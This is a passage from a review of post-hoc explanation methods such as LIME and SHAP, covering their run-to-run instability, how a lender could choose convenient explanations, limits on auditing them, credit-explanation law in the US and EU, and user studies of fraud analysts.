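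Krishna and colleagues also showed 25 researchers and practitioners pairs of explanations and asked which they would rely on. When the explanations disagreed, participants chose Kernel SHAP in 67% of the pairs that included it, and Gradient × Input, a gradient method, in only 7%. Their reasons included the method's theory or publication date (33%), how well the explanation matched their intuition (32%), and the belief that LIME and SHAP suit tabular data (23%).

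Intuition is a poor way to choose between conflicting explanations. LIME's original example was a classifier that relied on words from message headers, which people would not expect. Someone who kept whichever explanation looked most reasonable would be likely to discard the one that revealed such a fault. Having a choice also lets people pick the explanation that suits them.

The study's best-known figure is that 86% of respondents either used an arbitrary rule to resolve disagreements between explanations or had no way to resolve them. It is based on the 14 people who said they encountered such disagreements in their own work. Seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no method, and two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The sample is too small to support a precise percentage, and the answers date from early 2022 or before, but they show that these experienced users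 had no agreed procedure.

### What stability costs

Researchers have proposed many ways to make explanations steadier, and each has a price:

| Remedy | How it works | Price |
|---|---|---|
| S-LIME | Adds copies until the same features are likely to be chosen again | Up to 100 times as many model runs in its tests |
| DLIME | Replaces random copies with training records close to the input | Needs the training data, and can fit badly where few records are close |
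| Bayesian LIME | Reports how uncertain each score is | The user must choose prior assumptions and do more computation |
| Compress then explain (CTE) | Chooses a small background that closely resembles the training data | Takes an extra step, and rankings still vary |
| K-means background for SHAP | Replaces the background with the centres of clusters | Changes the quantity that SHAP estimates |
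| Repeated runs | Reports the spread of results | Five runs take five times as long |

S-LIME works by testing each choice that Lasso makes. It compares the gap between the two leading candidates with the amount by which that gap would vary between runs. If the gap is too small, the program calculates how many copies it needs:

new number = current number × (required ratio / observed ratio)²

Suppose 1,000 copies give a gap half as large as its typical variation. For a 5% risk of reversal, the gap must be about 1.64 times its typical variation, so the program needs roughly 11,000 copies. If the gap were half as large, the program would need four times as many. If two features matter exactly equally, no number of copies is enough, so the program has an upper limit.

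For the single tumour, a limit of 10,000 copies made the top four features identical in all 20 runs and raised the index for the top five from 0.59 to 0.85. For the 50 sepsis cases, a limit of 100,000 raised that index from 0.34 to 0.99. It is hard to tell how S-LIME compares with other variants of LIME. *Which LIME should I trust?* (2025), a survey of these variants, reports that researchers have no agreed standard for evaluating them and often compare a new version only with the original.

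SHAP's results vary less between runs when it uses more computation. In *Fidelity as a Scalar Representation for Post-Hoc XAI*, Tang, Esnaola and Panoutsos ran explanations 100 times per case on three datasets. A summary measure of SHAP's explanations varied less when the program sampled 80% of the possible groups of features instead of 20%. The same measure for LIME varied less with all of the background data than with a tenth of it.

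Better sampling reduces disagreement between runs but does not eliminate it with realistic amounts of computation. On Hwang and colleagues' borrower data, sampling with CTE lowered the share of pairs of runs that disagreed about the leading feature from 42.9% to 32.0%. They recommend doing several runs and reporting the spread, but a single set of explanations for 9,000 borrowers took about 24 hours on a data-centre graphics processor.

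The easiest way to make repeated runs agree is to fix the random seed, the number that determines a program's random draws. Every run then gives the same explanation, but this hides the variation without reducing it, because another seed might still have put a different feature first.

A K-means background can mislead in a similar way. In Hwang and colleagues' tests, it produced very little variation between runs. But for a decision tree trained on the borrower data, the top three features differed from those obtained with the full training data by more than the study's reference level in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for randomly drawn backgrounds. The K-means scores may be correct for their own simplified background, but a bank that wanted to compare an applicant with its real customers would get stable scores based on a different comparison group.

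SHAP scores can leave out what the reader needs even when they are calculated exactly and with the right background data, as happened when the three spam filters got identical scores.

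## Can an explanation be relied on when its provider has an interest in it?

A bank that refuses a loan usually writes the explanation as well. It trained the model, chose the explanation method and ran the program that calculated the explanation scores. The applicant sees only the letter explaining the refusal. A court or regulator may see many such letters but often can't inspect the model. If the applicant suspects that the bank turned her down because of where she lives, the bank has an interest in giving a different reason.

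Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022), in *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, call a situation adversarial when the provider and the recipient of an explanation want different things from it. In a cooperative situation they want the same thing. A company that builds a program for detecting skin cancer wants its doctors to have the most useful explanations available, and engineers looking for faults in their own model gain nothing by misleading themselves. An expert who expects to be consulted again also has a reason to be accurate, but a bank may send a refused applicant one letter and never deal with them again.

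*Fooling LIME and SHAP* (Slack, Hilgard and colleagues, 2020) showed that LIME and SHAP explanations could fail to reveal that a model discriminated by race or sex. An explanation that leaves out race is therefore weak evidence that the model ignores race.

### Several defensible explanations

Bordt and his colleagues' main argument doesn't require any deception. For a complicated model, they argue, there is generally no single true reason for a decision, even for an expert with full access. The spam filter that reacted to either "free" or "prize" is a simple case: each word alone was enough, so neither has the better claim to be the reason. An explanation method has to settle such questions by some rule. Several rules are reasonable, and the bank picks one. The paper illustrates how much depends on the bank's choices:

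| What the bank chooses | Illustration |
|---|---|
| The method | For one person and one model, SHAP gave the first of 12 features a large score, while DiCE, which looks for changes that would reverse the decision, ranked the ninth highest |
| The settings | LIME's scores depend on the width of its neighbourhood and the number of copies |
| The model | A linear regression and a random forest agreed on 94% of predictions about diabetes, but their SHAP values differed for a patient on whom they agreed |
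| The reference data | In an invented example with two groups of people, comparing a person with her own group instead of everyone moved almost all the credit from one feature to another |

The choice of reference data is easy to work through for a loan. Suppose that the model is a weighted sum in which living in certain postcodes adds 8 points to the predicted risk and each missed payment adds 5. The applicant lives in one of those postcodes and has missed two payments. A quarter of all applicants live in such postcodes, and the average applicant has missed one payment, both overall and in her area. The SHAP scores are:

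| Reference data | Postcode | Missed payments |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants | 8 × (1 − 0.25) = +6 | 5 × (2 − 1) = +5 |
| Applicants from the same postcodes | 8 × (1 − 1) = 0 | 5 × (2 − 1) = +5 |

Her postcode is the main reason for the high prediction if the bank uses the first comparison set, but isn't a reason at all if it uses the second. The bank can defend either choice, because it is sensible to compare someone with people in similar circumstances.

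Counterfactual explanations, such as "you would have received the loan if your income had been €10,000 higher", leave the bank a similar choice. Using a common type of black-box model on the German credit data, Bordt and colleagues found more than 100 of these explanations for each person. The bank could pick whichever was least likely to provoke a complaint. The options also depend on the model. Fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked for an ensemble of trees also worked for a logistic regression.

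A plausible explanation doesn't show that the model has learned anything. On breast tumour data, the SHAP scores of a classifier with 96% accuracy were hard to tell apart from those of the same kind of classifier trained on random labels.

Most of these results are illustrations on single cases. They show that the bank has a choice, but not how often the choice would change the main reason in a real refusal letter. Bordt and his co-authors also accept that an examiner could rule out some options, such as methods that barely respond to the model, and that researchers have found principled ways to set LIME's width. They think this still leaves a large and growing number of plausible methods and settings, with no objective reason to prefer one. Because LIME, SHAP and gradient methods often disagree, a bank with something to hide could choose the explanation that suits it.

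### How many decisions does an outsider need?

Refused applicants could pool their letters and check the explanations against each other. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) worked out how much data such a group, or a regulator who sees only decisions and explanations, would need.

They treat an explanation as a simple rule plus the region of similar cases in which the rule is supposed to hold. For example, the bank might tell an applicant that it refuses people who earn less than $30,000 and have missed more than two payments. The region is everyone who fits that description, and the rule is that they all get refused. An auditor with a random sample of applicants can look for others who fit the description and check whether the bank refused them too. Three quantities describe her task:

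- **Local loss** is the share of people in a region for whom the rule gives the wrong decision.
- **Explainability loss** is the share of all applicants whose explanation has a local loss of at least γ, a limit that the auditor sets. With γ at 10%, it is the share of applicants whose explanation is wrong for at least a tenth of its region.
- **Locality**, written λ, is the share of the population in the smallest region that any explanation covers.

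The auditor wants to estimate the explainability loss. Whatever procedure she uses, there is some model and some set of explanations for which her estimate will be wrong at least a third of the time if the number of decisions n in her sample satisfies

n ≤ c₀ / (ε × λ^(1 − c₁ε))

Here ε is the larger of the two error margins she allows, and c₀ and c₁ are fixed constants. When ε is small, the exponent is close to 1, so the number of decisions she needs grows almost in proportion to 1/λ. If the smallest region shrinks to a tenth of its size, she needs nearly ten times as many decisions.

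The bound grows in this way because a region's rule can be checked only against decisions about people inside that region. If one applicant in 1,000 fits the bank's description, finding 50 of them takes about 50,000 decisions. If one in a million fits, it takes about 50 million. The proof also rules out combining a little evidence from each of many regions, by constructing models that the auditor cannot tell apart using only a handful of cases per region.

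This is a worst-case result, and an ordinary model might be easier to audit. But an auditor who distrusts the bank can't assume it has given her an easy one.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg also prove that an audit can succeed when the regions are large. Their procedure splits the sample in two and uses one half to test the explanations in the other. Leaving aside logarithmic factors, it needs at most about

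1/ε₂² + 1/(λγ²ε₁²)

decisions, where ε₁ is the margin allowed on the limit γ and ε₂ is the margin allowed on the final estimate. This also grows in proportion to 1/λ, so the size of the regions largely decides whether an audit is feasible. The if-then rules that Anchors produces for small tables can cover enough people to be checked.

With many features, regions tend to be tiny. In one of the paper's examples, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model puts the middle sphere in one class and the other two in the opposite class. Any explanation that describes the model by a straight boundary inside a ball around a point on the outer sphere either is wrong for at least a sixth of its region or has a region containing at most 3^(1 − d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With 20 features, that is less than one case in a billion. The example is artificial, but flexible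 models commonly have the kind of curved boundary that causes the problem.

The theorem covers LIME only if one reads LIME's formula as a linear rule that holds near the input. It doesn't cover SHAP, which gives scores without a rule or a region where one would hold. SHAP scores are still hard to check, because a single list of scores implies nothing definite about how the bank treats anyone else, so an outsider can hardly refute it with other people's letters. An outsider who knows the prediction and the average can check that the scores add up to the difference between them, but anyone can invent scores with the right total.

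### Giving the examiner more access

The lower bound applies to an auditor who has to take whatever cases come along. A regulator who can submit invented applications can create as many cases in a small region as she needs. With about 400 applications that fit the bank's description, she could estimate the share of such people the model refuses to within 5 percentage points, however rare they are in the population. The applications have to be realistic, because a model's output for unrealistic ones is weak evidence of how it treats real customers. She also has to check that she is querying the model the bank really uses, for instance by running past applications through it and comparing the results with the letters.

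Bordt and colleagues conclude that at this point the bank's explanations are useless, because the examiner can test directly for whatever worries her. Using records she has chosen, she might compare groups' approval rates, either overall (demographic parity) or among people who would repay (equal opportunity). If the model approves 60% of 1,000 men and 45% of 1,000 women, the gap is very unlikely to be due to chance. The test takes 2,000 decisions and doesn't require finding rare applicants with similar circumstances.

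Outcome tests have limits too, because a gap in approval rates may come from differences in income and doesn't explain why the bank refused a particular applicant. The examiner can investigate further by changing only the sex or postcode on each application and running it again. A counterfactual explanation, such as that the applicant would have received the loan with €10,000 more, is also easy to check with a single query. But the query won't show whether the bank chose that explanation over many others to avoid mentioning her postcode.

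"Useless" seems too strong a word for explanations that the examiner computes herself. Bordt and his co-authors acknowledge that some of her tests might resemble explanation algorithms, and say what matters is that she designs and runs them. If she runs SHAP with reference data she chose, the bank's interests no longer affect that choice, though SHAP still has the weaknesses that don't depend on who runs it.

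A regulator could also fix the algorithm, reference data, number of samples and random seed in advance for every lender. A bank could then no longer try different settings until it got a convenient explanation, and scores from two banks would at least measure the same thing. To enforce this, the regulator would need access to the code and the data. Bordt and his colleagues agree that an examiner with such access could confirm that the bank had implemented its explanation method properly and with sensible settings, which would rule out manipulation at that step.

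Fixing the explanation settings would still leave the bank free to choose the model. If two models predict equally well, the bank can deploy the one with more convenient explanations, and an examiner will struggle to argue that an accurate model is the wrong one. Scores produced under fixed settings are therefore evidence about how the deployed model behaves on one agreed question, but they don't establish that the model is fair or that the top-scoring feature was the true reason for a decision.

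Banks have reason to resist publishing models that are valuable intellectual property. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg expect stiff opposition to such disclosure, so they instead propose a third-party auditor with privileged access. They do not specify exactly what access the auditor would need.

### What the law asks for

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, require lenders to give refused applicants specific reasons. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal regulator, set out how these rules apply to complex models in Circular 2022-03, the CFPB's *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). As the circular describes the rules:

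- The notice must give the principal reasons, and the lender may not leave out any factor that was one of them.
- The reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".
- It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score, or to tick the nearest reason on a sample form.
- The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

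The circular said that a lender may not use a complex algorithm if that means it can't give specific and accurate reasons, and that not understanding the model is no defence. A footnote added that post-hoc methods only approximate the model and that lenders must still be able to validate the approximation, which "may not be possible with less interpretable models".

These rules assume that a decision has principal reasons, but Bordt and his colleagues deny that this is true of complicated models. A lender that fills in the notice from the top SHAP scores also takes a legal risk, because a decisive feature can score zero, as the guarantor did in the credit example. The circular also quotes a court's view that having to explain decisions will discourage lenders from discriminating. That effect is weaker if a lender can discriminate and still give an innocent explanation.

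The CFPB withdrew the circular, along with 66 other guidance documents, in a notice in the Federal Register (2025), with effect from 12 May 2025. The agency described the withdrawals as "not necessarily final" and gave general grounds for them, including a policy of issuing guidance only where it reduces the burden on companies. In the notice, it did not dispute the circular's reasoning about algorithms. The Act and the regulation remain in place, so lenders still owe applicants specific reasons. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) argues that lawyers can still use the withdrawn documents in court.

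European law took longer to settle whether people have a right to an explanation at all. In 2022, Bordt and colleagues wrote that the Court of Justice of the European Union would have to decide what the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires. The court did so in 2025 in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), which shows what can happen when a company explains its own score.

A mobile phone operator refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her credit as too poor. Dun & Bradstreet told her that it had given certain facts about her "equal weighting" and claimed that trade secrecy protected the rest. According to the Vienna court that referred the case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good, which contradicted the assessment. An expert appointed by that court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose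 the formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that she could verify the explanation.

The Court of Justice ruled that people have "a genuine right to an explanation" of how such an automated decision came about. The company must concisely and intelligibly describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, however complex the model is. The Court did not adopt the expert's list. It held that a complicated formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't understand it. For a credit profile like this one, it suggested that a national court could accept a statement of how far different personal data would have changed the result. Such a statement is closer to a counterfactual explanation than to a list of SHAP scores, and an examiner with access to the model can check it.

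If a company claims that the information contains trade secrets, it must show that information to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. Austria could not keep a rule that normally denied access in such cases. The procedure lets the authority or court compare the explanation with the real calculation, the kind of access that Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg consider necessary. The ruling covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects, so it may not help a loan applicant if a loan officer made the final decision.

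The EU's AI Act also covers decisions in which a person takes part. Bordt and his colleagues, working from a draft, concluded that it required transparency from high-risk systems but arguably no explanations. Article 86 of the final text lets people ask for a clear and meaningful explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them, and of the decision's main elements.

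None of these texts names LIME or SHAP, or accepts any other method as sufficient. The withdrawn circular came closest, but it mentioned post-hoc methods only to warn that lenders had to validate them. A bank that bases its refusal letters on SHAP scores must therefore itself show that the reasons are accurate.

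## Do the explanations help people make better decisions?

A loan officer who learns that missed payments raised an applicant's predicted risk may remember that the bank recorded those payments wrongly, and overrule the model. She may also find the explanation so reasonable that she accepts a prediction she should have questioned, or spend a minute reading it and make the same decision she would have made without it. Researchers have to test the explanations on people to learn which of these happens most often, because no mathematical proof about LIME or SHAP can settle it.

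In experiments, explanations have been noticeably better at helping people judge whether a model is fit for use than at helping them decide individual cases with the model.

### Finding the fault in a bad model

Ribeiro and colleagues, who invented LIME, ran three studies with people in 2016. In the best known, they deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like.

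The team showed ten predictions from a classifier of huskies and wolves to 27 graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Eight predictions were correct, but the classifier had mistaken a husky in snow for a wolf and a wolf without snow for a husky. The students said whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. Three independent readers judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

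| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or the background as a possible cue | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

This is a large change for such a small group, and it went in the right direction. But no comparison group answered the questions twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look anyway. The study also didn't test a good classifier, so it can't show whether explanations would have made students distrust one too. And the fault was easy to recognise because everyone knows that snow isn't part of a wolf. A loan officer would struggle to see from a list of scores that a model gave slightly too much weight to time in the current job.

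The second study returned to the newsgroup messages about Christianity and atheism. One classifier learned from the original messages and the other from a cleaned version that left out many of the words that would not help classify other texts. The first classifier was more accurate on held-out newsgroup messages (94.0% against 88.6%) but less accurate on a new collection of web pages about the two subjects (57.3% against 69.0%). Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, saw explanations from both classifiers side by side, with six words for each of six messages, and chose the classifier they expected to do better in the real world.

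The workers were generally good at picking the cleaned classifier, which someone going by test accuracy would have rejected. LIME's explanations helped them more than those from a simpler method that removes influential words one at a time, though the simpler method also worked. Each version of the test had 100 workers, all of whom saw some kind of explanation, so the study doesn't measure how well people would have chosen from the messages and predictions alone.

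In the third study, crowd workers tried to repair the worse classifier by marking words it should ignore. Ten workers each marked words from ten explained messages, and the team retrained the classifier once for each worker. Five new workers then examined each of the ten results, and a third round brought the total to 250 classifiers. Accuracy on the web pages rose after each chain of three workers had spent about 11 minutes in total. When the program chose a varied set of messages for them, the workers removed about 200 words per chain, and at least half of the workers agreed on 174 of these.

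Ribeiro and his co-authors knew about the fault in the newsgroup data before they started, though they had not planted it, and it was again easy to recognise. The three studies are reasonable evidence that a list of influential features can expose a model's reliance on a crude, irrelevant cue. They don't test whether such a list helps someone use a broadly sound model to decide about one applicant.

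### Separating the explanation from the prediction

In an early study of SHAP, Lundberg and colleagues (2018) asked five anaesthetists to judge, from records of past operations, which patients were at risk of hypoxaemia, a shortage of oxygen in the blood. The results suggested that anaesthetists could make better decisions with a model's predictions and SHAP explanations than with neither. However, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design* that no group saw the predictions without the explanations, so the predictions alone may have produced the whole improvement.

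To isolate an explanation's effect on decisions, a study needs at least three conditions: participants see the case alone, the case with a prediction, or the case with a prediction and an explanation. Only the difference between the last two measures that effect. A fourth condition with a fake explanation is useful as a placebo, because any extra panel on the screen might make people stop and think.

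One reason to expect a small effect is that the explanation contains no new facts about the applicant, since the program computes it from the same application and model that produced the prediction. It can still help if it draws the officer's attention to something she had overlooked or shows that the model relied on something she knows to be wrong.

Many experiments ask people to predict a model's output instead of making real decisions. This is a natural test of whether they understand the model, and Hase and Bansal published one such experiment in 2020. But a loan officer, for example, rarely needs to predict the output, because it is on her screen. Amarasinghe and colleagues report that Buçinca and colleagues found, also in 2020, that how well people predicted the output did not indicate whether the explanations would help them with a real task.

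### Two trials with the same fraud analysts

Two trials used a real task, real data and the people who do the job. Both took place at an online retailer whose random forest gives each transaction a fraud score. The retailer automatically approves transactions with low scores and rejects those with high ones. Human analysts mostly review the cases in between.

In *How can I choose an explainer?*, Jesus, Bento and colleagues (2021) ran the first trial with three professional analysts. The analysts began with transaction data only, then also saw the model's score, and finally saw the score with an explanation. Each explanation listed six features, in red if they raised the score and green if they lowered it. The explanations came from LIME, TreeSHAP or TreeInterpreter, the last two of which work only on models built from decision trees. The team selected the transactions so that half were fraudulent,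 so guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

| What the analysts saw | Transactions | Correct decisions | Seconds per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 200 | 62.0% | 59.5 |
| Data and score | 200 | 51.0% | 44.6 |
| Data, score and LIME | 300 | 58.6% | 50.3 |
| Data, score and TreeInterpreter | 300 | 56.5% | 43.0 |
| Data, score and TreeSHAP | 300 | 59.7% | 45.7 |

The score made the analysts faster but much less accurate. Adding explanations appeared to recover some of the lost accuracy, but whichever explanation the analysts saw, they were still less accurate than with the data alone. Jesus and colleagues reported that the gain over the score alone was not statistically significant, but Amarasinghe and colleagues later described it as significant.

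Amarasinghe's team, which included several of the same researchers, repeated the trial in 2022 with the same three analysts, using transactions the analysts had not seen. This time 15% of the transactions were fraudulent, as in the retailer's real data, and analysts could send doubtful cases to a senior colleague, as they can at work. Each condition had 500 transactions. Two conditions used fake explanations: one listed randomly chosen features, and the other listed irrelevant details, such as the last two digits of the card number or whether the amount contained a 4.

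The team also measured results in money. Its measure is the share of possible revenue that the retailer loses through wrong decisions:

loss = (3 × value of approved fraud + 0.8 × value of rejected genuine sales) / (4 × value of all genuine sales)

Each genuine sale is multiplied by 4 to include the sale itself and three times its value for the customer's later purchases. Rejecting a genuine customer costs 0.8 times the sale on average, assuming a 50% chance of losing the sale and a 10% chance of losing the later purchases (0.5 + 0.1 × 3). Approving a fraud costs three times its value, to cover the goods, the card company's charges and the risk of attracting more fraud. The team chose these numbers from the retailer's data and conversations with the analysts. It also tried other reasonable values, and none produced a significant difference between conditions.

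Accuracy is a poor measure of how well analysts do this job. Suppose that 15 of 100 transactions, each worth $100, are fraudulent. The possible revenue is 4 × $8,500 = $34,000. An analyst who approved everything would lose 15 × $300 = $4,500, or 13.2% of that revenue. She would also be right 85% of the time, more often than the real analysts were in any condition.

| What the analysts saw | Revenue lost | Seconds per decision | Correct decisions | Fraud caught | Sent to a senior analyst |
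|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data only | 9.5% | 79.2 | 76.6% | 48.6% | 5.9% |
| Data and score | 8.9% | 51.3 | 82.2% | 49.3% | 2.2% |
| With TreeSHAP | 9.7% | 67.3 | 81.9% | 38.4% | 3.2% |
| With TreeInterpreter | 10.0% | 65.6 | 80.9% | 40.5% | 2.8% |
| With LIME | 11.6% | 57.7 | 83.2% | 38.7% | 2.6% |
| With random explanations | 9.0% | 56.3 | 82.7% | 38.7% | 1.2% |
| With irrelevant explanations | 9.7% | 62.2 | 81.2% | 29.9% | 1.6% |

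No explanation led to a lower loss than the score alone, and none of the differences in loss was statistically significant. The analysts did about as well with random features as with LIME or TreeSHAP. They were significantly slower with TreeSHAP and TreeInterpreter than with the score alone, but LIME did not slow them significantly.

The decision times include a ten-minute penalty for every case sent to a senior analyst. Showing the score saved 28 seconds per decision, but about 22 of those came from a drop of 3.7 percentage points in the share of cases sent to a senior analyst. Decisions took 16 seconds longer with TreeSHAP than with the score alone, and the penalty accounts for about 6 of those seconds. TreeSHAP was also 11 seconds slower than random explanations, entirely because of the penalty.

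### Why the conclusions reversed

The score did harm in the first trial and the explanations seemed to undo some of it, whereas in the second trial the score helped and the explanations added nothing. Amarasinghe and colleagues attribute the difference to the design, especially the artificial share of fraud in the first trial. Analysts who expect most transactions to be genuine will approve too many when half are fraudulent.

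The first trial's figures allow a check on part of this effect. If only 15% of transactions had been fraudulent and the analysts had made each kind of mistake at the same rate as in the trial, their accuracy would have been about 77% with the data only, 72% with the score, and between 78% and 81% with the explanations. The finding that analysts decide best from the data alone therefore depended on the trial's artificial mix of fraudulent and legitimate transactions.

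The score-only condition still ranks last under the same calculation, so the mixture doesn't directly explain why explanations beat the score in one trial and not in the other. The biggest change between the trials was in how the analysts performed with only the score. They caught 25% of the fraud and rejected 20% of genuine sales in the first trial, compared with 49% and 12% in the second. The results in the first trial were so poor that almost any later condition would have looked like an improvement.

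The change could have several causes. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that the analysts may have judged better when the share of fraud matched their experience. The analysts had also worked with the scores in an earlier experiment, and they could pass on the hardest cases. We can't tell from the two trials which of these mattered, but the second trial is the better guide to what explanations would do for this retailer, because it used the real share of fraud, the real choices and a measure of what mistakes cost.

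### What the second trial leaves open

A result of "no significant difference" can mean that the explanations had no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one. *A Case Study on Designing Evaluations of ML Explanations* (Martin, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports 90% confidence intervals for the analysts' losses of 6.8% to 11.2% with the score alone, 7.8% to 11.6% with TreeSHAP and 8.7% to 14.5% with LIME. If we treat the conditions as independent, TreeSHAP could have lowered the loss by as much as about 2.4 percentage points or raised it by as much as 3.4 compared with the score alone, and a change of either size would matter to a large retailer.

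With 500 transactions and a 15% fraud rate, each condition had only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of them with the score alone and 38% with TreeSHAP, but with so few frauds, a gap of that size could easily arise by chance.

LIME's loss of 11.6% may also be partly bad luck, because each condition used different transactions. Martin and colleagues calculated that the retailer's fraud model, deciding alone, would have lost 16.4% on the LIME set, 13.3% on the score-only set and 10.9% on the TreeSHAP set. These estimates are uncertain too, but they suggest that the analysts who saw LIME's explanations had harder cases.

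The explanation conditions ran in a fixed order, with TreeSHAP first and the fake explanations last. Amarasinghe and colleagues suspect that the analysts gradually got better at ignoring explanations. In interviews afterwards, one analyst said they had started ignoring explanations that made no sense and worked much faster as a result. Another read every explanation carefully and checked it against the data. The experiment itself may therefore have caused some of the extra time, since analysts with a queue of live transactions might not check so thoroughly.

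The trial also included only three analysts, although they were all the fraud analysts the partner organisation had. They received no feedback on their decisions during the trial, whereas in their normal work they regularly learn which cases they got wrong. With practice and feedback, they might have learned when to follow an explanation. The analysts also mainly saw transactions for which the model's predictions were uncertain, where explanations are probably least helpful.

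Martin and her colleagues also looked for useful information in the explanations without relying on the analysts. They trained separate models to detect fraud from the same material the analysts had seen, including any explanations, and tested them on the same transactions. The models lost 9.7% without explanations, 8.1% with TreeSHAP, 7.1% with TreeInterpreter and 10.3% with LIME, and the differences were again within the margin of error. The models are imperfect substitutes for fraud analysts and had only 1,000 training examples, but the result fits the view that the explanations added little information to the transaction and the score.

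The retailer might gain more by showing explanations in place of the transaction data than by adding them to it. Each transaction has 112 features, and an explanation lists six. When Martin's team gave the simulated users only the score and the explanation, the loss barely changed for TreeInterpreter (7.2%) and rose somewhat for TreeSHAP (9.7%), but it jumped to 15.2% for LIME. LIME's explanations varied much less from case to case. In the first trial, its most common feature appeared in 90% of the explanations, so that feature could hardly help anyone tell one transaction from another. No one has tested this shorter display on the analysts themselves, who said they consider almost every feature when a transaction looks genuine.

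### Tasks where explanations have helped

Results from one retailer may not apply elsewhere. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) re-analyses two controlled experiments, one on detecting deceptive texts and one on judging whether texts are positive or negative. It defines an explanation's practical value as the difference in people's accuracy with and without it. In the deception experiment, all three kinds of explanation reliably improved people's decisions.

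The same paper estimates that, compared with seeing only the prediction, people who used the explanations as well as possible could gain roughly 10% in one experiment and 15% in the other. Most of that gain would come from making better use of information already in the text. Explanations can therefore be valuable without adding facts, since a reader who doesn't know which words are typical of deceptive texts can learn from a model that has found them. Amarasinghe and colleagues suggest that their fraud model, by contrast, picked up the same signals the analysts already looked for.

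Broader surveys do not show a consistent benefit. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) summarises user studies in which people working with a model did better than the model alone, but explanations of single predictions did not help significantly more than showing people how confident the model was, which takes far less computation. The paper also describes an experiment in which meaningless explanations made it harder for the 60 participants to judge how well the system performed, and it cites a recent survey that found results were often inconsistent across studies.

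Feedback might make a difference, but few experiments have tested this. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025), a meta-analysis of experiments on people working with AI, counted ten studies that gave participants feedback on their performance during the main task. Only four of these included conditions both with and without explanations, on tasks such as predicting reoffending, classifying reviews and labelling images. None of those tasks is the everyday work of professionals like the fraud analysts, who could gain experience with a model over months.

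### Reported benefit and measured benefit

People who use explanations often say that they help. In the second fraud trial, the analysts rated their confidence and the quality of the information after each decision:

| What the analysts saw | Sure of the decision | Rated the information as high quality |
|---|---|---|
| Data only | 12% | 43% |
| Data and score | 24% | 54% |
| With TreeSHAP | 27% | 64% |
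| With TreeInterpreter | 33% | 60% |
| With LIME | 36% | 68% |

LIME got the best ratings on both questions but had the highest loss. If the analysts had really been more certain, they should have sent fewer cases to senior colleagues, and they did not. Some of the rise in confidence may reflect practice, since ratings went up from one stage to the next. However, practice can't explain why the fake explanations, which came last, got much lower ratings. The analysts could tell these were worse, yet their decisions were about as good as with the real ones.

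According to Amarasinghe and colleagues, Hase and Bansal also found that people's ratings of explanations had little or no relationship to how much the explanations helped them. In a 2020 study of data scientists who used interpretability tools, Kaur, Nori and colleagues found that some were enthusiastic about explanations they misunderstood and misused, so training in machine learning evidently does not prevent this problem.

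Researchers rarely measure whether explanations help people. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) reviewed 617 explainability papers from three leading machine-learning conferences in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning. About 77% of the papers proposed a new method and 76% claimed to demonstrate a concrete practical effect, but only 11% included a study with users. The papers covered many kinds of explanation, and 18% were mainly about feature attribution or the related maps that highlight parts of an image.

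These percentages are approximate because a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, classified the papers. The researchers checked 25 of its answers by hand and agreed with 88%. The error rate of about 12% is as large as the share of papers with user studies, so the true share could be noticeably different. The review also left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where such studies are more common. In medicine, *A Survey of the Application of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Biomedical Informatics* (Eshkiki, Tanhaei and colleagues, 2025) found that 44% of 43 selected papers proposed some form of human-centred validation.

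Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 researchers and practitioners about a recent project in which they had used post-hoc explanations. Feature attribution was by far the most common choice, with 24 of them (70.6%) using it. Asked how far the explanations had helped them achieve their goals, they answered:

| Answer | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Helped significantly | 15 (44.1%) |
| Helped moderately | 11 (32.4%) |
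| Helped slightly | 5 (14.7%) |
| Didn't help at all | 1 (2.9%) |
| Not applicable | 2 (5.9%) |

This is the most favourable recent evidence, and it deserves some weight because the respondents had used the methods in their own work. But their answers cover every kind of explanation they used, so we can't tell how many found feature attribution in particular helpful. About 71% worked at universities and only 18% in industry. Moshkovitz and colleagues warn that people who had found explanations useful may have been more willing to take part.

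Few of the respondents had evidence that would show if their impression was wrong. Only four had run a user study. Fifteen did not know how to check the quality of an explanation, and five had assumed that their explanations were correct because they matched expectations. An explanation that agrees with what an expert already believes can seem helpful because it makes her more confident in the model and in her own judgement, even though her decision has not changed.

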